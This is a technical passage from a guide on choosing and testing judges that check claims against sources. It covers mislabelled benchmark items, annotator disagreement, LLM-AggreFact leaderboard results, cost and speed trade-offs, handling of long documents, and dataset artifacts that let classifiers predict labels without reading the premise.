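In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined how such problems affect comparisons between judges that check claims against documents. They drew on 14 benchmarks, including 11 from the LLM-AggreFact collection. They first used a language model to remove statements that can't be verified without context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" is undefined. They also removed claims that nearly copied the document and balanced the number of "attributable" and "not attributable" items, which left 1,749 items in total.

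They then searched for doubtful labels in three steps:

1. Four language models gave a verdict and reasons for every item. At least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label on about 40% of items.
2. Another model, with three separate prompts, checked whether the reasons covered the whole claim, matched the verdict and followed from the evidence. Only items that passed all three checks remained, which left 344.
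3. Two of the paper's authors independently reviewed each remaining item. They agreed on only 52% at first, so the team reviewed many of the disagreements again.

The team found 117 mislabelled items (6.7% of the 1,749) and 159 ambiguous ones (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong. So when a model disagreed with the label and its reasons passed the checks, the item was mislabelled or ambiguous about 80% of the time.

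Missing or indirect context was the main cause of 38% of the ambiguous cases, and vague or ambiguous wording caused 30%. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Red Devils" means Manchester United. Numerical precision accounted for 10%.

Seo and colleagues corrected the mislabelled items, removed the ambiguous ones and re-ranked nine judges. The scores below are macro F1, which averages a judge's performance on the two labels. The four judges not shown kept their ranks.

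| Judge | Score before (rank) | Score after (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth. Its half-point gap to fourth place means little, but it went from 0.7 points ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind.

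The search method may explain part of this change. Reviewers saw an item only if at least one of four general language models had labelled it differently from the benchmark, so every correction moved a label towards such a model's answer. Errors that all four models shared with the benchmark went uncorrected. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking to limit this bias, but other general models may label items similarly and so benefit too.

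They also warn against applying the combined 16% to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the data and did not review every item.

Judges differed widely in strictness on the ambiguous items. Without worked examples in its prompt, o1 accepted 81% to 87% of the claims in each of the three largest categories of ambiguity, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 51% to 58%. With nine worked examples, o1 accepted 53% to 60%. Changing the prompt can therefore change whether a judge accepts many borderline claims, and a test set without such claims would not reveal this.

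### Whether language models reproduce the spread

A judge that outputs probabilities could in principle show that readers are divided, for example by giving entailment 0.6 and neutral 0.4. The classifiers in the ChaosNLI study did this poorly. On the MultiNLI items, none came closer to the distribution of human labels than a guess of one third for each label.

Newer models that reason in writing before they answer have not clearly solved the problem of predicting annotator disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested models across 60 experimental setups and three tasks in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*. They found that reasoning trained with automatically checkable rewards made models worse at predicting disagreement, while simple step-by-step prompting helped models trained on human feedback.

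Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI and found more benefit from reasoning. On the MultiNLI items, reasoning brought six of the seven closer to the distribution of human labels, although it lowered accuracy against the majority label in five.

Each model then read reasoning that another model had written. The choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on these items, but only 9% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched people's labels. The choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in that match. The reasoning largely determined the top answer, while the probabilities of the other answers depended mostly on the model.

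*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models that process text and images against five annotators per item. The best models matched the majority label on more than 90% of the text items, but the models' uncertainty was only weakly related to the annotators'. An entailment probability of 0.6 is therefore not good evidence that six in ten readers would accept the claim.

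### Why "neutral" is the least stable label

Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, argue that the "neutral" label combines items where a reader finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction with items where there are strong reasons for both. Annotator instructions also differ between datasets, with some defining neutral as "might be correct" and others as "neither". In the SNLI and MultiNLI data the paper discusses, neutral is the most common label among items with less than 80% agreement and the least common among unanimous ones.

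Labels can also change when items are relabelled. Riedler and colleagues collected new labels for 225 SNLI items originally labelled neutral, and the new majority label was entailment for 31 of them. In VariErr, annotators often stood by neutral labels that other annotators rejected. Of the 153 explanations for neutral labels that failed review, 92 failed only because the other annotators rejected them.

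Better instructions may reduce disagreement. In *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), experts who worked from explicit definitions confirmed 94% of neutral labels and 90% of contradictions. Confirmation needed only two of three votes, so these percentages could include many split decisions.

Disagreement over whether an item is neutral or a contradiction does not affect a source check, because the check stops both. A filter that removes injected instructions stops only contradictions, so the choice of label determines whether it should stop the item. The table applies both rules to the Sir James item and to an item from Choi's paper with the hypothesis "Most studies are not planned well."

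| Item | Entailment / neutral / contradiction | Source check | Injection filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sir James | 63 / 35 / 2 | 63 accept, 37 stop | 98 accept, 2 stop |
| Planned studies | 6 / 53 / 41 | 6 accept, 94 stop | 59 accept, 41 stop |

Raters nearly all agree on whether a source check should accept or stop the second item, even though its labels look more contested. Developers should therefore convert labels into accept and stop decisions before measuring agreement.

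A source check makes most of its errors when distinguishing entailment from neutral. If the test labels come from lenient annotators, a strict judge will appear to produce many false rejects. A developer who then lowers the acceptance cut-off will let through claims that the sources make likely but don't entail.

### Three ways to handle split items

**Dropping split items** takes little effort, and SNLI and MultiNLI already exclude items without a majority from their standard labels. In the example of judges A and B, the scores would be 95% and 98%, which correctly reflect their performance on clear items. But these scores would hide that A accepts every split item and B rejects every one. Ambiguous claims will still reach the gate in use, and the developer will have no estimate of how many get through.

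**Scoring against the distribution.** Nie and colleagues compare the raters' shares p with the judge's probabilities q using the Jensen–Shannon distance. If m is the average of p and q, the distance is

√(½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)).

With base-2 logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the item that splits 60 to 40, the results are:

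| Judge's probabilities (entailment / neutral / contradiction) | Majority label | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 / 0 | right | 0.00 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 / 0 | wrong | 0.17 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | right | 0.49 |
| 0 / 1 / 0 | wrong | 0.63 |
| 0 / 0 / 1 | wrong | 1.00 |

Scoring against the majority label gives no credit to the judge in the second row, which is close to the raters, and full credit to the overconfident judge in the third row.

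The main cost is the labels, for which ChaosNLI paid up to about five cents each. At that price, 100 labels per item cost up to about $5, or $5,000 for a test set of 1,000 items. The distribution also includes people's mistakes, and matching it well does not determine whether the gate should accept an item. A developer could decide that an item should be accepted only if at least 90% of raters chose entailment. Under that rule, the gate should stop the 60–40 item, and the judge that labeled it "neutral" is right.

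A person can review disputed cases by consulting the source, correcting mistakes and applying the gate's written standard. This takes far more time per label. The four VariErr annotators each spent about 41 hours on 500 items, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item. In a running system, review also delays the answer.

A single reviewer without a written standard may just replace the annotators' disagreement with a personal preference. Annotators' confidence is a poor sign of whether an item is contested. Riedler and colleagues found that annotators who split three to two on text items still rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 6 on average, compared with 5.4 when all five agreed. Because one confident label will not show that others disagree, at least two people should label each item independently before a reviewer settles the disagreements.

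## Choosing between a small classifier, a fact-checking model and a general language model

A developer who has labelled test cases can compare the three main options for checking claims against a source: a small NLI classifier, a fact-checking model and a prompted general language model. The classifier has up to a few hundred million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can run on an ordinary computer. A fact-checking model usually has one to eight billion parameters and extra training on pairs of documents and claims.

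Since September 2026, developers have also been able to buy *decision models*, which combine features of these categories. They accept text and questions as a language model does, but return only numbers, such as the probability that a statement is true (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*).

### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

Most published comparisons use LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets. Each item has a document, a claim and a yes-or-no label for whether the document supports the claim. Neutral and contradicted claims both get a "no", as they would in a source check.

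| Dataset | Origin of the claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | news summaries of several sentences | 501 | 57 |
| AggreFact-XSum | one-sentence news summaries | 285 | 273 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | summaries of interviews | 554 | 172 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | summaries of meetings | 622 | 150 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia | 111 | 247 |
| REVEAL | models' reasoning steps | 400 | 1,310 |
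| ClaimVerify | answers from AI search engines | 789 | 299 |
| FactCheck-GPT | chatbot answers | 376 | 1,190 |
| ExpertQA | answers to experts' questions | 2,971 | 731 |
| LFQA | long answers to questions | 1,121 | 790 |
| RAGTruth | text generated from supplied documents | 15,102 | 1,269 |

The maintainers added RAGTruth after the benchmark's release, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, so some older averages cover only ten datasets.

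A judge's score is the simple average of its balanced accuracy on each of the eleven datasets. RAGTruth therefore counts for one eleventh of the score, although it supplies 56% of the claims. AggreFact-CNN has 57 unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the score by 100/(57 × 2 × 11), or 0.08 points. The same shift would take 265 changed verdicts on supported RAGTruth claims.

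### The best scores in late 2026

A combination of models, described in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), has the highest average, 79.51 on the full test set of 29,320 claims. The system ran every claim through two decision models, and also through a general language model unless the first two were both confident that the document supported the claim. Evidence against a claim counted only if two of the three models agreed. The best single model, nimble-v4-max from Bespoke Labs, scored 79.45. Changing the verdict on one unsupported AggreFact-CNN claim would move the average by more than that gap, and the 95% interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.47 to 80.53, so the two are tied.

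Two smaller fact-checking models can run on modest hardware. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained to reason before it answers. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-billion-parameter model for companies, such as banks, that need to keep documents on their own machines and explain each decision. The table compares both with the leading models and some older ones.

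| Judge | Type | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | three models combined | undisclosed | 79.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | decision model | 27 billion | 79.5 |
| Clef | decision model | 27 billion | 79.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | decision model | 27 billion | 78.7 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | decision model | undisclosed | 78.7 |
| d1-ultra | decision model | undisclosed | 78.5 |
| ThinknCheck | fact-checking model | 1 billion | 78.1 |
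| Qwen3-32B | general model | 32 billion | 77.6 |
| MiniCheck-7B | fact-checking model | 7 billion | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general model | undisclosed | 77.2 |
| HalluGuard | fact-checking model | 4 billion | 75.7 |

Special training helped HalluGuard less than its design might suggest. The general model it started from, Qwen3-4B, scored 73.8. Training added 11.2 points on Wikipedia claims and 8.8 on search-engine answers, but only 0.3 on RAGTruth, and it lowered the score on AggreFact-CNN by 3.8. Qwen3-32B, which Bergeron and colleagues ran with the same prompt and no special training, scored almost two points higher than HalluGuard.

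The newest general models have had only partial tests. On a sample of 2,992 claims, an unnamed frontier model working alone scored 79.6 and GauntletScore scored 80.0, a difference well within chance. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a score of 73.8 for GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Jev scored 73.3 on the same claims, more than five points below its result on the full test set, so these two scores are not comparable with those in the table and are useful for little beyond comparing the two models with each other.

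Earlier checkers now serve mainly as baselines. SummaC, a 2022 method built on NLI classifiers, averages 67.9 on the original ten datasets. AlignScore followed in 2023. The best of the first MiniCheck models, released in 2024, averaged 74.7, showing that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4. Progress since then has been slow, partly because some of the benchmark's labels are wrong or debatable. All the leading systems still score about 60 on ExpertQA, where guessing would score 50.

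### Cost, speed and repeatability

The leading options are almost equally accurate, but their prices differ widely. Do Rosario and Atef calculated that Jev costs $0.048 per thousand claims and GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, costs $8.93, or 187 times as much. A service that checks a million claims a month would pay about $48 for Jev or $8,930 for Astra. Raising Astra's reasoning effort increased its price to $10.70 per thousand claims and its score by 0.3 points, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

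For models that developers host themselves, the cost depends on the hardware. LLM-AggreFact estimates that running a small model over the whole benchmark costs about $1, compared with as much as $100 for GPT-4. GauntletScore is probably among the expensive options, because it called its general model for about four in five claims. Its makers, who sell the system, do not disclose how much they spent or which three models they used.

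A judge's speed depends on how much text it has to write. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), the small classifier HHEM finished a question-answering test in 10 minutes, while a checker that took a language model through several steps needed about 8 hours. A decision model avoids much of this delay because it writes nothing. In one request timed in Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), the decision model Jev answered four questions in 0.45 seconds, while the general model Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds.

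Results from hosted models can also be hard to repeat. When Do Rosario and Atef compared two runs of Jev on identical claims, seven of the 495 verdicts changed and the average moved by 0.8 points, more than the gap between Jev and Astra. Providers can also change or retire a hosted model. A classifier with fixed weights on the developer's own machine gives practically the same scores every time, so old decisions are easier to audit.

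### Equal averages, different mistakes

Balanced accuracy gives the same score to a judge that accepts too much and one that rejects too much. Hobbs and Hinson published both error rates for the 2,992-claim sample:

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 32.2% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 33.4% | 77.8% |
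| General model | 79.7% | 20.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 22.5% | 80.0% |

Decision model A and the general model are one point apart on the benchmark's measure, but at a gate model A would let through over 50% more unsupported claims. The comparison of Jev and Astra also found the general model stricter, with false-accept rates of 23.2% for Jev and 14.1% for Astra. Two studies on one benchmark do not prove that general models are always stricter. A developer can also make a decision model stricter by requiring a higher probability before accepting a claim. GPT-6 Astra's interface doesn't expose its probabilities, so the developer can only reword the prompt.

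In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five judges: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, MiniCheck-7B and two smaller MiniCheck models. They used LLM-AggreFact's validation data, splitting RAGTruth into its four parts for a total of 14 datasets.

GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-7B had similar averages, 76.2 and 77.4, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia found that, of the claims at least one of the two called unsupported, both flagged fewer than 50% on five datasets and fewer than 65% on nine. A developer studying a system's failures would therefore see a noticeably different set depending on which judge they used.

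The balance between the two kinds of error also varied across datasets. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck-7B had nearly the reverse rates and the same balanced accuracy. So a developer can't assume that a judge that is strict or lenient on one kind of text will be equally so on another.

All five judges relied on shared wording. Godbole and Jia measured how many of a claim's two-word sequences also appeared in the document. In summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that overlapped most with their source. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that used different words. This is a problem for a gate because a model can easily copy a sentence from the source with one name changed, which is hard for a reader to notice.

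### Why an imperfect judge distorts comparisons between systems

Developers also use judges to measure how often a system makes unsupported claims, for example before and after a change. Let e be the true share of unsupported claims, a the share of supported claims the judge accepts and c the share of unsupported claims it catches. The judge then reports an error rate of

r = c·e + (1 − a)(1 − e).

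A lenient judge (a = 0.9, c = 0.6) and a strict judge (a = 0.6, c = 0.9) both have a balanced accuracy of 75%.

| True error rate | Lenient judge reports | Strict judge reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 45% |
| 40% | 30% | 60% |

The lenient judge makes the better system look worse than it is and the worse one look better. The real gap between the systems is 30 points, but the measured gap is 15 points with either judge, because r changes by only a + c − 1 = 0.5 points for each one-point change in e.

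Godbole and Jia found errors of this size in practice. On the interview summaries, all five judges had a balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but GPT-4-turbo's estimate of the remaining error rate was 12.3 points too low and that of the RoBERTa-based MiniCheck model was 11.2 points too high. For whole summaries, which count as failures if even one sentence is unsupported, the errors were 18.3 and 21.2 points.

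The formula assumes that a judge makes the same mistakes on every system, and this assumption failed too. On RAGTruth's news items, GPT-4-turbo overstated the error rate by 7.3 points for small systems and 0.8 points for large ones. Across eight datasets with enough systems to compare, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of system pairs and MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%, either by reporting a false difference or by missing a real one. No judge reversed the order of two systems that people had rated as significantly different.

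Public rankings of language models may have this problem too. Hobbs and Hinson cite a leaderboard, scored by the judge HHEM, on which Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 12.1% in October 2026, against 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model may be less faithful, or it may paraphrase more and lose points for that. Only human labels on both models' output could show which is true.

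Human labels for one system's outputs can make a judge's estimates of other systems' error rates more accurate. Godbole and Jia adjusted MiniCheck-7B's cut-off until its reported error rate for one system matched the human one, then applied that cut-off to the other systems. On RAGTruth's question-answering items, this reduced the average misestimate from 14.4 points to 3.4. Choosing the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy, the leaderboard's measure, instead raised the misestimate to 20.2 points, and it made the estimates worse on all four parts of RAGTruth.

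### Long documents and scattered evidence

Small classifiers can process only a limited amount of text at once, and the crudest way to handle a longer document is to cut off the end. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) ran a 184-million-parameter NLI classifier on a laptop and kept only the first 800 characters of each premise, or about 130 words. In LLM-AggreFact's test set, 71% of claims come with a document of at least 200 words, so a judge with this limit would miss part of the document for most claims.

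Splitting keeps the whole document. The developer divides document d into passages d₁ to d_K, scores claim x against each one and keeps the highest score:

score(d, x) = max over k of score(dₖ, x).

Under this rule, one supporting passage is enough, so the judge can accept a claim that a later passage retracts.

The opposite error occurs when no single passage contains all the support. Suppose one passage states that Orbis bought Lena Park's company in 2019, and another that every company Orbis bought that year moved to Leeds. Only together do they entail that Park's company moved to Leeds. Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, give a case in which two passages had entailment scores of 0.03 and 0.12 separately and 0.63 when joined. Taking the maximum or average of the two separate scores would still miss the support, because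 each score was based on only one passage.

Godbole and Jia isolated the effect of splitting documents by running MiniCheck-7B once on whole documents and once on passages of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). On the longer documents, splitting made the judge accept 6% fewer claims on average, with drops for both supported and unsupported claims. They also looked at claims whose wording matched the whole document better than any single passage, a sign that the evidence was scattered. On eight of eleven datasets, splitting changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from "supported" to "unsupported". Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%.

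SummaC splits the source and the summary into sentences, compares every source sentence with every summary sentence, keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence and averages these scores. *Explainable Hallucination through Natural Language Inference Mapping* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents HaluMap, which adds a calibration step. NLI classifiers sometimes find contradictions between sentences of the same coherent document, and HaluMap treats these as background noise. It scores each source sentence against the source's own sentences and subtracts the average from that sentence's scores against the summary. If a source sentence has a contradiction score of 0.7 with a summary sentence but averages 0.6 with its own document, the adjusted score is 0.1.

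Calibration raised HaluMap's average score on ten LLM-AggreFact datasets from 67.8 to 69.6. Scores rose by 4.7 points on one-sentence news summaries and 3.9 on Wikipedia claims, but fell slightly on three datasets. The calibrated average is still about five points below that of the first MiniCheck models, though HaluMap needs no training of its own.

The step has drawbacks that the average doesn't show. Checking a five-sentence summary against a 100-sentence source takes 500 comparisons, and calibration adds 10,000 more, although a developer can store those and reuse them for the same source. The step also assumes that a source doesn't contradict itself, but an article with a retraction does, and a set of retrieved web pages may. Because HaluMap still scores sentences in pairs, it can't help with the claim about Lena Park's company.

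To handle such claims, Yang and Huang group related passages before the classifier reads them. They tested this on questions that need facts from two documents, with a correct or an invented answer chosen at random. HHEM alone was right 52.9% of the time, close to guessing. Adding grouping, a filter for non-factual sentences and a second small model that weighs relevance raised accuracy to 82.4%, at 85 milliseconds per check. GPT-4o scored 81.2%. Grouping relies on similar wording, and the system did badly on RAGTruth answers written from structured data, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 41. Flagging every answer would have scored 78.

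A judge with a large input limit can check a long document without splitting it. HalluGuard's limit is 32,768 tokens, enough for a long report. But a document that fits may still be hard to check. Decision model A in the GauntletScore study scored 80.2 on documents under 200 words and 74.7 on those of 800 words or more, though the two groups also contain different mixes of datasets.

Checking a claim in parts can help even when splitting the source would make the results worse. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN, while decision model A caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from checking each sentence of a summary against the full article, which exposed a single wrong detail. The same strictness led GauntletScore to reject more supported claims on WiCE, where it accepted 71% of them and model A accepted 88%.

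### A rule for choosing

- **A small classifier** suits short sources and claims that a single passage can settle. It is the natural choice when documents must stay on a cheap local machine or a verdict has to arrive within a fraction of a second.
- **A fact-checking model** suits longer documents that must stay in-house, especially when a reviewer needs a written reason for each verdict. The developer's documents should resemble those it was tested on.
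- **A decision model** suits very high volumes, provided that the text may go to an outside provider or the developer can host a large model. It also gives the developer a probability to adjust.
- **A general language model** is worth its price when false accepts are costly and volume is low, or when the standard for acceptance is unusual enough to need written instructions.

If two options fit, the developer should run both on the same labelled claims from the pipeline and choose the one with fewer false accepts at a tolerable rate of false rejects.

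The leaderboard is not enough to choose a judge, because a judge's error rates vary too much between kinds of text. On the full test set, decision model A accepted 33% of unsupported claims on average, but the rate was 16% for chatbot answers in FactCheck-GPT and 63% for news summaries in AggreFact-CNN. A publisher who relied on the average could miss nearly twice as many unsupported summaries as expected. Text from outside the benchmark can be harder still. MiniCheck-7B averaged 77.4 on the benchmark but scored 50.0, the same as random guessing, on the scientific claims that *ThinknCheck* used as a further test.

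## Testing whether the judge reads both texts

An entailment judge can score well on a benchmark without comparing the two texts. It may predict the label from the wording of the hypothesis alone, or use facts learned in training to judge whether the hypothesis is true. Neither shortcut works at a gate. If a hospital's chatbot tells a patient that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the gate has to check that the hospital's own leaflet supports the claim, not just that the claim sounds right.

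### How crowdworkers gave away the labels

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the crowdworkers who wrote SNLI's captions often made a true caption by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a neutral caption, they often added a detail the photo left open, using words like "tall", "sad" or "because". For a contradiction, they often used a negation or an incompatible activity such as sleeping, or wrote about cats, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

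The instructions may have encouraged these habits. In their example, based on a caption about two dogs in a field, the true caption used a general word ("animals") and the neutral one added a purpose ("to catch a stick").

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, measured how strongly particular words predict the label in SNLI:

| Word in the hypothesis | Usual label | Share of hypotheses with the word that have this label |
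|---|---|---|
| "outdoors" | entailment | 78.8% |
| "vacation" | neutral | 91.0% |
| "cats" | contradiction | 93.4% |

The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

### Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

Two studies in 2018 trained classifiers without giving them the premise. If the label depended on both texts, such a classifier should do no better than the majority baseline, which is the accuracy from always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier used only words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, against a baseline of 34.3%, and 53.9% of MultiNLI, against 35.4%.

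Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from each of ten datasets. On six of them, it beat the majority-class baseline, which always guesses the most common label. The table gives five of the ten results.

| Dataset | How its authors obtained the hypotheses | Hypothesis alone | Majority baseline |
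|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | crowdworkers wrote them to fit a label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | crowdworkers wrote them to fit a label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | a program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | exam questions and answers, reworded | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | rules altered existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |

The gain was largest on datasets where people were asked to write the hypotheses, but automatically constructed datasets can also contain clues. On SPR, the network without premises beat the 80.6% scored by the best published system that used them.

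To test whether ordinary classifiers use the clues in these datasets, Gururangan and colleagues called the items their premise-blind classifier got right "easy" and the rest "hard". The best NLI model they tested scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues used a stricter split, in which the wording of every hard item points to a wrong label. RoBERTa, a stronger classifier, scored 98.9% on their easy items and 75.8% on their hard ones. Its overall accuracy was 91.7%, even though it got about one in four of the items with misleading wording wrong.

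### The word-overlap shortcut

Some clues to the label depend on both texts, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't detect them. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A classifier that sees both texts can learn from this to predict entailment when they share words.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS test to catch this shortcut, and described it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). It targets three heuristics, each of which accepts a hypothesis that does not follow:

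| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap:** every word of the hypothesis is in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" | "The doctor paid the actor" |
| **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" | "The actor danced" |
| **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" | "The artist slept" |

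The heuristic gives the right answer on half of the HANS items and the wrong answer on the rest. The four models in the study, all trained on MultiNLI, labelled nearly everything as entailment, so they were almost always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise and did far worse than guessing when it didn't. MultiNLI's test set had not exposed this because it has few items in which the hypothesis shares the premise's words but doesn't follow from it.

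When a judge checks a claim against its source, every such error is a false accept. Newer judges still have a milder form of this weakness, as Godbole and Jia found with their five fact-checking judges. Paraphrase models make related mistakes when two sentences use the same words in a different order.

### What debiasing achieved

The obvious remedy is to delete training items that contain strong clues. Liu and colleagues tried this on SNLI with InferSent, an older neural network, using several thresholds for what counted as a clue.

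| Training data | Easy items | Hard items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 97.2% | 58.9% | 38.3 |
| 44% left, chosen at random | 96.9% | 56.0% | 40.9 |
| 44% left after removing clues | 86.4% | 61.5% | 24.9 |
| 4% left after removing clues | 64.6% | 56.0% | 8.6 |

Removing clues helped on hard items, where scores were 5.5 points higher than after randomly deleting the same amount. But the gap between easy and hard items narrowed mostly because performance on easy items got worse, and in the last row both scores are below those of the original model. A smaller gap is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

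Deleting items can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in entailed and neutral items, so it becomes a clue that an item is not a contradiction.

Product-of-experts training keeps all the data. During training, the developer multiplies the judge's probabilities by those of a hypothesis-only model, so the judge gains little from learning clues that model already uses. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) is a recent example. The method can counter only the clues that the hypothesis-only model picks up, which exclude word overlap between the two texts.

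### Clues in data written by language models

Developers now often use language models to write training data, as MiniCheck's developers did. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the instructions SNLI's crowdworkers had received. The researchers then trained a classifier on each set of hypotheses, without the premises, and tested it on all the sets. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

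| Classifier trained on hypotheses by | Tested on crowdworkers | Tested on Llama 2 | Tested on Mistral 7B | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The models left stronger clues than people did. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. The clues also transfer. A classifier trained on crowdworkers' hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on the crowdworkers'. A developer who trains a judge on one model's data and tests it on another's has therefore not ruled out that the judge relies on these clues.

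Those three models are old, but the problem persists. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 write one set of new items under MultiNLI's instructions and another under instructions that ruled out the best-known clues. A simple classifier that was trained on MultiNLI and never saw the premises was right on 65.5% of the first set and 41.9% of the second, so careful instructions remove much of the problem.

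They then gave the items to eight current language models with all the nouns deleted, and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

If a model scores 90% normally and 70% without nouns, and chance is 33.3%, then R is about 65%. For all eight models, R was higher on the MultiNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the clue-free ones (37% to 57%). Deleting everything except nouns and verbs, which removes small words such as "not", reversed this order for all seven models tested. The models could not have memorised the items, because the premises came from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Most items had only one human label, so the comparison between styles is more reliable than the exact percentages.

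### Judges that already know the answer

Language models can take another shortcut by relying on information from their training instead of the premise. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) replaced premises with random ones that did not entail the hypotheses. Models still predicted entailment, more often when they classified the hypothesis itself as true.

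This knowledge can make an evidence benchmark nearly useless for testing whether a model reads the evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 real-world claims. It was right on 81.0% from the claim alone and 87.3% with the correct evidence, a difference of four claims. With passages from a simple search instead, accuracy fell to 38.1%. This drop shows that the evidence did influence the model, which the first two scores could not have shown.

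Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested directly whether judges' verdicts depend on the evidence. Each judge gave a verdict on a claim and cited the sentences it relied on. The researchers deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated this for four rounds. A judge that relies on the text should switch to "not enough information" and lose all of its original accuracy. The results are for FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia articles.

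| Judge | Original accuracy | Share lost after one deletion | Share lost after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 55% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 44% | 68% |
| The same Llama, standard fact-checking training | 96.2% | 11% | 11% |
| The same Llama, trained with deletions | 95.7% | 99% | 100% |

The figures after one deletion exaggerate the problem somewhat, because other sentences may still support the claim. Remaining support can't explain the fourth row, where the judge kept almost 90% of its accuracy after four rounds of deletion. Standard training had taught it to give the right verdict whether or not the evidence was there.

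The last row shows that training can fix this. Deng and colleagues paired each training example with a copy that lacked the evidence and was labeled "not enough information". The two trained judges have almost the same ordinary accuracy, so a leaderboard would not separate them. But on climate claims, which were unfamiliar to both, the judge trained with deletions scored 74.9%, against 84.5% for the one with standard training.

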